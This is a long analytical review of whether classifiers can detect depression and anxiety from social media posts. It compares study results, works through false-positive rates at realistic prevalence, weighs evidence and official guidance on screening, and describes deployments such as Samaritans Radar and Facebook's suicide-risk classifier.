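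The gap is probably smaller for collections such as Losada and Crestani's, because a statement of diagnosis is better evidence than a passing use of the word "depressed", but the circularity is similar. Kelley and colleagues cite a study that labelled people by the mental health forums they used, then classified them using only their posts in other forums. Its F1 scores rarely exceeded 0.5.

Relying on public disclosure causes a further problem that careful labelling can't solve. People who announce a diagnosis to strangers have usually seen a doctor already. Early detection is meant to help people who have done neither, so a dataset built from such announcements contains hardly any of them.

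### Predicting a questionnaire score

For their main test, Kelley and colleagues calculated LIWC categories for each day of each participant's activity over the previous 12 months. They then trained a regression model on 70% of the participants to predict the depression questionnaire score itself. Participants had tweeted a median of 6,432 words, about 80 times as much text as three average Reddit posts.

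On the remaining participants, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.16 with the real scores and explained 2.5% of the variation between people. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a user with an above-average predicted score has about a 55% chance of having an above-average real score, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Classifying users as depressed or not depressed did no better, with a best AUC of 0.59.

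More text improved the predictions slightly. The model explained 1.0% of the variation when the researchers included anyone with five days of tweets, which could mean as few as 43 words, and 3.4% when they required at least 500 words. The results in between varied erratically, from slightly below zero at 200 words to 4.4% at 400, so none of these figures is precise. The model explained 4.3% among the quarter of users with the most data and had no predictive value in the less active half.

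Many studies avoid the problem by leaving such users out. Kelley and colleagues note that other studies have required at least 500 words per person, including a 2018 study by Eichstaedt and colleagues that used Facebook posts to predict depression diagnoses in medical records. Depressed users in the first Reddit collection averaged about 27 words a post, so 500 words would be 18 or 19 of their posts. Kelley and colleagues also cite evidence that Facebook posts may be more informative than tweets, which might explain part of the difference between studies.

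### A much better result, and why to doubt it

Reece, Reagan and colleagues also recruited consenting Twitter users for *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data* (2017), and obtained far higher scores. The depressed group was 105 participants who gave the date of their first depression diagnosis and scored high on a symptom questionnaire. The comparison group was 99 participants who had never been diagnosed with depression. The median participant had posted about 860 tweets. For the depressed group, the researchers used only tweets from before the diagnosis. The classifier had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.52, and they report that it identified depression earlier and more accurately than trained health professionals do.

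The classifier was tested on days of tweets rather than on people. The researchers combined each person's tweets for a day into one example and put a random 70% of the 74,990 examples in the training data. Each participant contributed about 370 days on average, so about 250 of them went into training and the rest into the test. The classifier could therefore score well by recognising people it had already seen. One sign of this is that the second most important feature was the average number of words per tweet, which looks more like a personal habit than a symptom. The most important feature, a rating of how happy the words are on a scale from 1 to 9, averaged 6.01 in the depressed group and 6.15 in the healthy group, a small difference to account for a precision of 0.85.

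The comparison with doctors is also loose, as Reece and colleagues partly acknowledge. They compare their result with a pooled analysis of general practitioners who diagnosed without questionnaires, in which only 42% of the depression diagnoses were correct. Those doctors saw ordinary patients, many with other complaints, and judged each person once. Even so, their recall was 0.51, nearly the same as the classifier's.

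Reece and colleagues fairly criticize the earlier work by De Choudhury and colleagues, in which words such as "diagnosis" and "antidepressants" were significant predictors. This suggests that some participants already knew they were ill and were writing about their treatment. Using only tweets from before the first diagnosis reduces this problem but does not remove it, since people often suspect depression long before a doctor confirms it.

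### Students who had to post at least three times

A small Russian study used about as little text as is needed to test the claims about three posts. For *Measuring adolescents' well-being*, Sivak and Smirnov (2020) gave the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire to 144 students aged 16 and 17 at a selective school in Moscow. A program rated how negative the students' posts from a four-month period were on VK, Russia's most popular social network. The main analysis covered the 61 students who had written three to 200 posts.

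Students with higher depression scores tended to write more negative posts. The correlation was 0.23 for average negativity and 0.24 for the share of strongly negative posts. The correlations for anxiety were 0.08 and 0.14, which the researchers treat as no relationship. The evidence for a difference between the two conditions is weak. With 61 students, even the depression correlations narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.07 and 0.06), and the uncertainty ranges for depression and anxiety overlap widely. A study would need roughly 130 students to detect a correlation of 0.24 reliably.

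The size of the correlation with depression also depended on the minimum number of posts required per student. Sivak and Smirnov chose three because most students wrote little. When they tried higher minimums, the correlation was not statistically significant at most settings, because each increase left fewer students.

Their averages allow a rough estimate of how a classifier would perform on three posts. Strongly negative posts made up 22% of posts by students with moderately severe or severe depression, 8.6% of posts by students with mild or moderate symptoms, and 2% of posts by students with none. If a classifier flagged anyone with at least one strongly negative post among three, and posts were independent of each other, it would flag about 52% of the first group, 24% of the second and 6% of the third. Given the number of students in each group at this school, nearly six in ten flags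 would go to students with milder symptoms or none.

The table shows how much text each of these studies used.

| Study | People | Text per person | Measure of illness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernala and colleagues, classifier trained on patients | 29 in the test | Median over 20,000 posts | Clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia | AUC 0.82 |
| Reece and colleagues | 204 | Median about 860 tweets | Reported diagnosis and questionnaire | Precision 0.85, recall 0.52, per day |
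| Kelley and colleagues | 1,006 | Median 6,432 words | Questionnaire | Correlation 0.16 |
| Sivak and Smirnov | 61 | 3 to 200 posts | PHQ-9 | Correlation 0.23 to 0.24 |

### Do newer models change the picture?

Kelley and colleagues used a dictionary of word categories, a crude way to analyze tweets, so their 0.16 shouldn't be taken as an upper limit. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang found a much higher average (0.74) for models that use embeddings, but that average comes partly from interview transcripts, and people reveal more when they answer questions about their mood than when they post about unrelated topics.

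The best recent comparison with questionnaires is probably that of Xu and colleagues, whose method relies on GPT-5.2. It placed only 40% of users in the correct one of four severity bands, compared with 25% for random choice, and it needed long posting histories.

Some language models that are now long out of date did much worse. In *Classifying Social Media Users Before and After Depression Diagnosis*, Alhamed, Ive and Specia (2024) asked GPT-3 and Google's Bard to judge from a week of a person's tweets whether that person was depressed, and about half of the answers matched the labels. But the labels were doubtful, because the researchers counted every week before a person's diagnosis as not depressed. Reece and colleagues cite research in which more than half of patients had first become depressed at least six months before their diagnosis, so a perfect judge would have disagreed with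 many of the labels.

### An episode or a temperament?

Depression can come and go, but most data sets give each user a single label. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers apply one stated diagnosis to posts from periods of widely varying length, and that they have not examined how this affects the classifiers trained on those posts. If the label covers five years and the illness lasted eight months, most of the posts used to train a classifier as examples of depression were written while the person was well.

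Alhamed and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing people with themselves. They found 120 Twitter users who had given the month and year of their diagnosis, collected tweets from three years on either side of it, and trained classifiers to classify a week's tweets as coming from before or after the diagnosis. BERT was right 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when given only tweets containing words related to symptoms.

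These scores are too high to reflect mood alone. The users' writing hardly differed in LIWC categories before and after diagnosis, and two simpler classifiers did no better than 60%. The dates of the tweets offer an easier explanation. The users had announced their diagnoses by February 2019, and for those diagnosed recently, the following three years included the pandemic. A network can often guess a tweet's year from what it mentions, and in this data the year is a strong clue to whether the tweet came before or after diagnosis.

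Reece and colleagues found better evidence of change over time. They gave a statistical model the daily tweets without labels, and it divided the days into two states, one of which resembled the depressed group. The estimated probability of being in that state was slightly raised nine months before diagnosis, rose markedly about three months before, and began to fall three to four months after. This is what one would expect if tweets changed with the illness, but the curve is an average over the whole group, and individual histories may look nothing like it.

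Kelley and colleagues, however, cite another of their studies, in which people's use of depression-related language did not change significantly between periods of illness and wellness. They find this reassuring because it means the year of tweets they analyzed was not too long a window. But it would be a problem for early detection. If this language stays the same when a person recovers, a classifier that relies on it identifies people prone to depression and can't tell when they need help.

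### Depression, anxiety or distress in general

Kelley and colleagues also tested whether their model had learned anything specific to depression. They used the model trained on depression scores, unchanged, to predict participants' scores on the other questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Variation explained by the depression model |
|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions) | 3.5% |
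| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol abuse, impulsivity | None |

The depression model predicted anxiety at least as well as it predicted depression. With about 300 people in the test, the differences between the upper rows could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the model was specific to depression. People with one condition often have the other. Kelley and colleagues cite a finding that someone with major depression is 8.2 times as likely as someone without it to have been diagnosed with generalised anxiety disorder. Of the pairs of conditions they examined, depression and generalised anxiety had the most similar language.

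The word "I" was not specific to depression in this study either. The researchers trained a separate model for each questionnaire 100 times. The model used first-person singular pronouns as a predictor every time for generalised anxiety and about two thirds of the time for depression. After the researchers statistically removed the overlap between conditions, the pronouns were most closely associated with compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts.

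These results are relevant to Utsa's classifier, which relied on pronouns to detect anxiety. The best of the nine models that Kelley and colleagues trained explained 4.5% of the variation in generalised anxiety. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.6 for separating the more anxious half of users from the rest. Utsa's classifier had an AUC of 0.95, but it was separating single posts in anxiety forums from those in general forums.

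Utsa offers the comparison with interview transcripts as clinical support. The comparison covers 35 people, and nine of 12 features differed in the same direction as on Reddit. It did not test the classifier on the interviews, so it gives no accuracy figure. Three features differed significantly in both settings: the share of negative words, the share of positive words, and an overall rating of tone. These measures overlap so much that they are close to a single finding. Other features differed in opposite directions in the two settings. For example, anxious Reddit users wrote longer posts than control users, but the distressed interviewees used fewer words than the others.

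The measure is the larger weakness. Utsa's introduction describes the interviewees as people with diagnosed anxiety disorders, but the study divided them by score on the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its self-harm question. Utsa acknowledges this later, and argues that 60% to 70% of people with depression or anxiety also have the other. If so, the check supports the idea that some features reflect distress in general, but it can't show that they reflect anxiety.

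How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged user. Reece and colleagues found similar signals for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, but they consider the distinction unimportant in screening because a clinician will make it during the assessment. That is reasonable if an assessment follows. Kelley and colleagues reply that specificity is crucial if a flag is meant to guide the choice of treatment. It would also be crucial for an automated message that told somebody they might be depressed.

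### Who is misjudged

A classifier can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups. In Kelley and colleagues' sample, women had higher depression scores than men, and younger people had higher scores than older ones. Age and gender alone explained 3.9% of the variation in depression. A year of tweets explained less, and adding the tweets to age and gender raised the figure to only 4.5%. The tweets therefore seem to have contributed mostly information about age and gender, which people reveal in how they write. A classifier that relies on this information will tend to flag young women who are well and miss older men who are ill. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) examines such differences in accuracy by gender and race.

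Many classifiers depend on features of English. Spanish speakers, for example, normally leave out the word for "I" because the verb shows who is speaking, so a classifier that counts pronouns would find far fewer of them. Kelley et al. and Ernala et al. both limited their studies to English and warn against extending the results to other populations.

Posting habits also differ between cultures. Kelley and colleagues cite evidence that users in China and India post questions more often than users in Britain and the United States. Utsa's classifier appears to treat questions as a sign that the writer is not anxious. If so, it would be more likely to miss anxious people in places where users often post questions.

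Loss of interest and tiredness are symptoms of depression, but the evidence is mixed on whether depressed people post less. De Choudhury and colleagues found depressed users less active, while Kelley and colleagues found that people with more symptoms tweeted and replied more. In Alhamed and colleagues' data, the total number of posts stayed about the same after diagnosis, but users wrote fewer tweets of their own and many more replies, which often contained personal disclosures. A classifier that reads only original posts would miss these replies, as would a person scrolling through the user's timeline.

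Studies rarely include the people who post least. Kelley and colleagues excluded 345 recruits because they had tweeted on fewer than five days or wrote mostly in another language. Reece and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than five tweets. In the Moscow study, two students wrote more than 200 posts in four months and 61 wrote between three and 200. The other 81, more than half of the students in that school, apparently wrote fewer than three, which was too little to assess.

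### What a weak predictor can add

Researchers who defend this work rarely claim that posts can replace an assessment. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), which discusses some of the earliest models from their developers' point of view, lists the models' clinical validity as an important question raised by the research. It also raises the question of how posts might complement data from outside social media.

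Kelley and colleagues had poor results, but they argue that weak predictors are normal in psychiatry and that combining several from different sources might provide useful information about an individual. Childhood adversity, a well-established correlate of mental illness, predicts mental health problems at age 18 with an AUC of only 0.58. They also cite a large analysis in which no reliable correlation between brain scans and psychological symptoms exceeded 0.16, the same figure they obtained from tweets.

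Weak predictors can explain more of the variation in depression together than alone, but real predictors overlap, which limits the gain. If predictors were independent, the shares of variation they explain would add up, so ten that each correlate with depression at 0.16 would together explain about 26% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.51. Tweets alone explained 2.5% and age and gender explained 3.9%, but the combined model explained 4.5%, less than the 6.4% expected if the two were unrelated.

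A classifier that Ernala and colleagues trained on patients flagged 14 of the 20 new patients and only one of the nine volunteers, so posts can carry information about illness when a classifier learns from patients. With 29 people in the test, its true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.97. To get better labels, they recommend that computer scientists work with clinicians and that patients donate their posts along with their diagnoses.

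The usefulness of posts also depends on what other information is available. Nearly all the evidence in this field measures how well posts predict a questionnaire score or a diagnosis. In a clinic, a nurse can get the questionnaire score in a few minutes by asking the nine questions of the PHQ-9, so a patient's tweets would be useful only if they added information that the answers lacked. The case for using posts is stronger where nobody can ask the questions.

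## What would happen if a platform screened everyone?

Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 100,000 new users, 5,000 of whom (5%) have the condition it is meant to detect, and the classifier's error rates are the same as in its own test. Its recall and false positive rate then determine how many people it flags. Parapar and colleagues report a recall of 0.94 for the system with the best F1 in the 2025 eRisk competition, and the system's precision implies that it flagged about 29 of the 807 control users, or 3.6%. Utsa's anxiety classifier, which classified single posts, had a recall of 0.86 and wrongly flagged 6.2% of control posts. The BERT classifier that Kulkarni and colleagues ran on users' first 100 posts flagged 44.5% of the diagnosed users and about 6.5% of the controls.

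| Classifier | Ill users flagged, 5% prevalence | Well users flagged | Share of flags that are right | Ill users flagged, 1% prevalence | Well users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best eRisk 2025 system | 4,700 | 3,400 | 58% | 940 | 3,600 | 21% |
| Utsa, single posts | 4,300 | 5,900 | 42% | 860 | 6,100 | 12% |
| BERT, first 100 posts | 2,200 | 6,200 | 26% | 445 | 6,400 | 6% |

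If 1% of users are ill rather than 5%, there are four fifths fewer ill people to find, but the system wrongly flags almost the same number of well people, because nearly everyone is well in both cases. At 1%, only about one in five of the people flagged by even the best system would be ill.

The realistic prevalence depends on whom the platform wants to find. WHO estimates that about 4% of people have depression at any one time. The figure is higher over a whole year. The share of Canadians who had had a major depressive episode in the previous 12 months rose from 4.7% in 2012 to 7.6% in 2022, according to *Recommendations on screening adults for depression with a screening tool* (2025) by the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, a panel of volunteer clinicians and methodologists that writes primary care guidelines. Surveys of symptoms give higher figures still. In autumn 2022,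 16% of adults in Great Britain, and 28% of those aged 16 to 29, reported more severe depressive symptoms.

The 1% case is relevant because most people with depression probably know or suspect that they have it. In the English survey described earlier, 84% of people with a common mental health condition already believed they had had one. If the same were true of the 5,000 depressed newcomers, about 800 would be unaware of their condition. If the eRisk system recognised them as easily as the others, it would flag about 750 of them, so about one in 11 of its 8,100 flags would go to a depressed person who was unaware. The real share is probably lower, because the system learned from people who had announced a diagnosis.

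Assuming that error rates stay the same also favours the classifiers, which tend to do worse on a new platform. If the eRisk system's false positive rate doubled, the share of its flags that were correct would drop from 58% to 41%. Its test also covered far more than a newcomer's first week. The control users' histories averaged 296 threads over about 958 days, and the 3.6% false positive rate includes false flags raised at any point in those histories.

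A platform could choose a more cautious system, such as one that the team ELiRF-UPV entered in eRisk 2025, which had a precision of 0.83 and wrongly flagged about 1.2% of control users. If 5% of users were ill, 67% of its flags would be right, but it would miss more than half of the ill users.

### Why balanced tests hide the false flags

The odds that a flag is right are the odds that a random user is ill, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate:

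odds that a flag is right = (ill users ÷ well users) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Utsa's classifier flagged 85.9% of the test posts from anxiety forums and 6.2% of the others, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Half of the test posts came from anxiety forums, so about 14 of every 15 flags were correct, a precision of 93%. If 5% of a platform's users were ill, there would be 19 well users for every ill one. At the same flagging rates, the odds that a flag was correct would be 14 to 19, and precision would fall to 42%. If 1% were ill, the odds would be 14 to 99 and precision about 12%.

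Utsa argues that a precision of 93% minimises false alarms and makes the method suitable for large-scale screening. The conclusion does not follow, because that precision depends on a mix of posts that no platform has. Utsa also recommends telling users how accurate the system is, including the 93% figure. At 5% prevalence, that figure would be more than double the true chance that a flag is right.

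By this formula, a classifier's recall would have to be 99 times its false positive rate for half of its flags to be right at 1% prevalence. With Utsa's recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of well users, a seventh of Utsa's actual rate.

### How a questionnaire compares

Questionnaires have the same problem. The Canadian Task Force estimates, from a meta-analysis of individual patients' data, that if a clinic gave 100 people the PHQ-9 and used the common cut-off of 10, nine people with depression and 13 without it would score above the cut-off. The clinic would therefore need to assess 22 people to find nine with depression. Two people with depression and 76 without it would score below the cut-off.

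Those figures assume that 11% of the people tested are depressed. If 5% were depressed and the error rates stayed the same, the PHQ-9 would flag about 4,100 people with depression and 13,900 without it for every 100,000 tested, so 23% of its flags would be right. *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), an evidence review by the UK National Screening Committee, which advises UK ministers and the NHS, cites studies with fewer false positives. Their error rates would raise that share to between 31% and 42%. The review also cites studies in the general population in which only 10% to 32% of flags from versions of the PHQ were right.

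The GAD-7 questionnaire detects 79% of people with generalised anxiety disorder and wrongly flags 11% of people without it, according to *Anxiety Disorders in Adults* (2023) from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that makes recommendations on preventive care. If 5% of the people screened had the disorder, about 27% of positive results would be correct.

The precision figures for the eRisk system and the PHQ-9 are not directly comparable. Researchers check the PHQ-9, which asks people directly about their symptoms, against diagnostic interviews, whereas the eRisk organisers checked their systems against users' own statements that they had a diagnosis. This difference may explain why the eRisk system looks more than twice as precise. Kelley and colleagues trained a classifier on questionnaire scores, and it had 52% recall and a 37% false positive rate. With those error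 rates, a platform would flag 2,600 ill and about 35,000 well people among the 100,000 newcomers. Only 7% of the flags would be right, compared with 5% if the platform picked users at random.

### Does finding people early help them?

Accurate screening is useful only if the people it identifies end up better off than they would have been without it. The clearest test is to randomly assign people to be screened or not and compare their health later. Both groups must have access to the same treatment, because otherwise any difference could be due to extra treatment rather than screening.

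The Canadian Task Force found only three trials that met this standard. The participants were American adults who had recently had acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or similar emergency), British adults seeing a doctor about osteoarthritis, and mothers in Hong Kong two months after giving birth. In the heart trial, screening probably made little or no difference to depression symptoms. The Task Force rated the evidence from the other two as very uncertain.

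Screening brought no clear benefit in the heart trial, CODIACS-QoL. The researchers assigned 1,500 patients with no history of depression to three groups of about 500. Patients in the first group filled in the PHQ-8, and the researchers told their doctors about high scores. The researchers also offered high scorers treatment, which was stepped up if they did not improve. In the second group, the researchers screened patients and told their doctors about high scores but offered no treatment. The third group had usual care without screening. After 18 months, the average PHQ-8 scores were 3.63, 3.60 and 3.69. Quality of life changed by the same amount in all three groups, and the number of days free of depression did not differ significantly.

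Supporters of screening could fairly argue that the trial may have been unable to detect a benefit to a minority of patients. The average score was far below the cut-off of 10, so most patients had little depression to treat, and a large improvement in a few would barely change the average. Screening a whole population also mostly reaches people who have nothing to gain from it.

A Dutch trial with 531 stroke patients compared hospitals that offered a screening consultation with a nurse to hospitals that did not. After a year, depression scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. One of four quality-of-life measures improved slightly, but probably by too little for patients to notice. The consultation also covered cognitive problems and help with self-management, so this gain may not have come from the depression screening.

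The largest study, from Taiwan, compared nearly five million adults aged 40 and over who attended a health check-up with the same number who had not yet attended one. The check-up included two questions about depression. The screened group started treatment for depression at a 63% higher rate and entered psychiatric hospital at a 7% lower rate. The suicide rate did not differ overall, although it was higher among screened people aged 65 and over. The study was not randomized. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but people who attend check-ups may be healthier in ways the data don't show, and the check-up included more than the two questions. The study makes it plausible that screening leads to more treatment, but it is weaker evidence that the treatment prevented serious illness.

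There is less evidence on screening for anxiety. The USPSTF found two trials, with 918 participants in total, and neither showed a difference in anxiety or depression after 13 to 22 weeks.

The people whom doctors overlook may be less ill on average. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* describes a WHO study in 15 cities, which found that patients with unrecognised depression had milder symptoms at the outset and did no worse afterwards. Later studies suggest that doctors still miss a significant minority of people who might benefit from treatment. The UK National Screening Committee's review found no eligible study of whether treating mild depression detected by screening leads to better results after two years.

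None of the trials above used posts to decide whom to offer care. The UK review searched for studies of any kind of depression screening in adults, published between August 2019 and September 2025, and found three: the heart, stroke and Taiwanese studies. It did not cover trials in teenagers or trials that followed people for less than a year. Whether acting on a flag from posts helps people therefore has to be inferred from questionnaire trials, most of which found no benefit.

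A platform could run a direct trial by flagging users, offering help to a random half of them, and asking both halves to complete a questionnaire six months later. The trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 58% of the flagged users are ill, one in ten of those who are ill starts treatment because of the offer, and treatment reduces symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations, about the effect that USPSTF reports for psychological treatment of anxiety disorders in primary care. The average benefit across all the flagged users would be 0.02 standard deviations, and the trial would need nearly 30,000 people in each half to detect it reliably. A large platform could recruit that many people, though few clinics could.

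### Why the official recommendations differ

| Body | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2023 | Screen all adults | Screen adults up to the age of 64; insufficient evidence from 65 |
| Canadian Task Force, 2025 | Do not screen all adults with a questionnaire and cut-off score | Guideline covers depression only |
| UK National Screening Committee, 2020, under review in 2026 | Do not screen | Do not screen for mental health conditions in pregnancy or after birth |

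The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force kept its recommendation to screen all adults for depression and recommended anxiety screening for the first time (*U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Issues Final Recommendation Statements on Screening*, 2023). MDedge, a medical news service, reported that the task force based its depression recommendation on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit.

For anxiety, USPSTF reached the same conclusion, although neither of the two trials that tested screening directly showed a benefit. It reasoned that short questionnaires detect generalised anxiety disorder adequately and treatment reduces symptoms, so finding more people should improve their health. The weak point is the assumption that people found by screening respond to treatment like the patients in treatment trials, many of whom had sought help. Psychological treatment had a small but clear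 effect in trials of primary care patients with anxiety disorders. In trials that included both patients with anxiety and patients with depression, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The Canadian Task Force gives more weight to direct trials and to cost. It strongly recommends against screening, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Its rule is to advise against any new service that would certainly use significant resources and has not been shown to help. USPSTF's procedures exclude the cost of providing a service, so the two panels could agree on every trial and still disagree about the recommendation.

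The Canadian Task Force encourages doctors to ask patients regularly how they are, and its recommendation does not apply to people with symptoms or a history of depression. It objects to giving every adult a questionnaire and letting the score determine what happens next. A platform that flagged users above a threshold would be doing much the same thing, without a doctor involved.

The UK National Screening Committee did not recommend depression screening in 2020 because the test would wrongly identify many people, and it was unclear whether screening would reduce the harm from depression, whether treating milder depression prevented more severe depression, and how well the UK identified and managed the condition. In *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026), the committee proposes to stop reviewing the topic until important new evidence appears. The consultation closed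 on 3 August, and the committee's blog had listed no decision by mid-October. In June the committee also repeated its advice against screening for mental health conditions in pregnancy and after birth because the available tests were not good at predicting illness, according to its *Minutes published of UK NSC June 2026 meeting* (2026).

All three bodies considered questionnaires that people knowingly fill in, usually at a clinic, and they disagree about whether that helps. Even the American position therefore offers little support for screening from posts, which starts without a clinician and with a less well-tested tool.

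### Who follows up a flag?

USPSTF makes its recommendation on anxiety conditional on a clinician confirming a positive result and the patient then having access to treatment. In a clinic, the doctor or nurse who gives the questionnaire usually knows who the patient is and has a professional duty to act on the result. A platform has no such relationship with its users and may not know a user's real name, country or doctor.

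Somebody would have to take on that duty before the platform flagged anyone. The platform could employ clinicians, pay an outside service, or tell the user and leave the next step to them. The last option is the cheapest, but nobody would check whether the flag was right or whether the user found help. Utsa asks for human oversight, a way for users to contest a prediction, and links to real support. Utsa also calls detection without any connected help "ethically indefensible".

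The eRisk system would produce 8,100 flags per 100,000 users, which would take about 4,050 hours to assess at half an hour each. If a clinician can offer 1,500 hours of appointments a year, that is 2.7 years of one person's work. By WHO's count, the median country has 13.5 mental health workers of every kind per 100,000 people, so a single round of screening would use up a fifth of their year. Assessment by family doctors would spread the work. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) published comments from an outside reviewer of its draft, who pointed out that the vast majority of people with a positive questionnaire would not go on to a psychiatric assessment.

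A second test would reduce the number of flags. If the platform invited flagged users to complete the PHQ-9, and everyone did, about 3,850 of the 4,700 ill users and 500 of the 3,400 well ones would score above the cut-off, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a healthy person who writes gloomy posts may also give gloomy answers. The second test would also miss about 850 ill users, as well as any who ignored the invitation.

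The platform would also need a deadline for following up on each flag. The PHQ-9 covers the last two weeks, so a score is soon out of date. A flag based on several months of posts is harder to date, and by the time a clinician calls, the episode may have passed or become much worse. A post that mentions suicide would need a faster response than one about poor sleep. Even ordinary health services don't follow up with everyone they screen who has symptoms. Of more than 60,000 people screened in a study that the UK review cites, 7% had raised symptoms of depression or suicidal thoughts. Eight weeks later, 70% of those had received medication, a referral or follow-up care, but around 1,300 people had received none of these.

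Treatment may not be available even after a clinician confirms the flag. USPSTF cites figures showing that only 11% of American adults with an anxiety disorder started treatment within a year of its onset, and that the median delay was 23 years. Where a service is full, each person flagged by a platform competes with somebody on the waiting list. If flagged users took the available appointments in the proportions shown in the table above, well people would fill 42% of them under the eRisk system and 74% under the BERT classifier. The Canadian Task Force expects questionnaire screening to similarly divert resources from people with known mental health problems.

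The platform could flag only as many people as clinicians can assess. If they can assess 50 people a week, it would refer the 50 with the highest scores. Everyone flagged could then get follow-up, but the highest scores probably belong to people who write openly about their depression, and many of them already know they have it.

### What mistakes cost

The harms of a false flag depend on what the platform does with it. The USPSTF lists unnecessary referrals, overdiagnosis, unnecessary treatment, labelling and stigma, and notes that a diagnosis is more stigmatising in some cultures and occupations than others. A grieving person may start to worry that they are ill, or take medication whose side effects outweigh any benefit.

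In overdiagnosis, unlike a false positive, the person has symptoms, but they are mild and would have passed without treatment. About 11% of people have symptoms of depression that fall short of the full diagnosis, according to the UK review. They are about three times as likely as people without symptoms to develop a more severe disorder, which is an argument for finding them. But some studies suggest that only 10% to 12% of them do, so treating them all would mostly mean treating people who would never have become seriously ill.

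These harms are plausible, but researchers have hardly measured them, so the case against screening also relies on inference. None of the trials that the Canadian Task Force reviewed directly measured false positives or overdiagnosis, and the one trial that compared harms from antidepressants found no difference between groups.

The BERT classifier would miss about 2,800 of the 5,000 ill users, and the eRisk system about 300. Missed users who don't know that the platform is screening them are no worse off than before. But if the platform advertises its screening, a worried user or parent may take the lack of a flag as a sign of good health and put off seeing a doctor.

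Platforms can lower the cost of both mistakes by making the response milder. Instead of telling users that they may be depressed, a platform could show them a helpline, a self-test or a guide to finding treatment. A flag does more good than harm on average if

benefit to an ill person ÷ harm to a well person > well users flagged ÷ ill users flagged

At 5% prevalence, the eRisk system would flag an average of 0.7 well people for every ill person it flags. At 1% prevalence, the BERT classifier would flag about 14. An unwanted link wastes only a few seconds of a well person's time, so helping one ill person find a clinic could easily justify showing the link to 14 well people. An unnecessary psychiatric assessment or a note in someone's medical record would be harder to justify.

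If the offer is harmless enough to justify 14 wasted messages for each useful one, the platform might as well show it to all its users. At 5% prevalence, 19 well people would see it for each ill one, but it would miss no one who was ill and the platform would not need to analyse anyone's posts. The classifier would then be worth using only if people stop noticing a message that everyone sees, or if a well-timed offer works better than a permanent link. Either is possible, and a platform could test both in experiments.

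A soft offer, such as a link on a screen, may also achieve very little, since stronger prompts have had poor results. In CODIACS-QoL, telling doctors their patients' scores made no measurable difference, and in Taiwan few people with a positive result started treatment even after an in-person check-up.

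## Who has screened people from their posts, and what does the law allow?

No large platform has publicly acknowledged screening its users for depression or anxiety. Organisations that have scanned people's writing on a large scale were mostly looking for signs of suicide or self-harm. That is a different task, because most people with depression never attempt suicide.

| System | What it read | What it looked for | Who learned the result |
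|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar, 2014 | Tweets by a subscriber's friends | Signs of struggling to cope | The subscriber |
| Facebook and Instagram scanning, since 2017 | Posts, live videos and the comments on them | Suicide risk | Company reviewers, sometimes emergency services |
| Facebook research for marketers, 2017 | Young users' posts and pictures | Moods such as "stressed" and "anxious" | An advertiser |
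| Instagram and Facebook parent alerts, 2026 | Searches by teenagers | Suicide and self-harm terms | Parents who use supervision tools |
| Gaggle and similar school software | Searches and writing on school accounts and devices | Suicide, self-harm, bullying, violence | Company reviewers, school staff, sometimes police |

Only the 2017 research covered anything like anxiety, and it dealt with passing moods rather than disorders. Radar came closest to depression because it covered people who were struggling to cope, and they are not necessarily suicidal.

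### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched the Radar app on 29 October 2014. After a Twitter user signed up on a website, the app checked their friends' tweets against a list of keywords and phrases. When a tweet matched, the user received an email with a link to it and advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet they had missed. Twitter's head of safety outreach praised the app in the launch announcement.

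Nobody told the friends about the app or asked for their agreement. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reports that they could opt out by sending Samaritans a direct message, but only those who had heard of the app could do so. Users with mental health problems objected that it would make people censor their tweets and that a bully could sign up as easily as a friend. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that some felt more vulnerable because of it.

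The charity suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it for good in March 2015, deleting all its data. Radar checked one tweet at a time against a keyword list, which must have produced many false alerts. But the objections that ended the project were mainly about consent and safety, so people would have objected to a more accurate program too.

### Facebook's search for suicidal posts

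Facebook had long allowed users to report posts by friends who seemed suicidal, and in 2017 it added a classifier that looks for such posts. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the classifier scores the text of a post and its comments. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, then combines these scores with the day and time of posting. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" tend to appear under more serious cases than comments such as "Call anytime."

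Early versions were not useful because they flagged too many harmless posts, such as complaints about having "so much homework I want to kill myself". The engineers solved this by replacing the ordinary posts used as negative examples with posts that users had reported as suicidal but trained reviewers had judged harmless. Losada and Crestani chose some of their control users for a similar reason.

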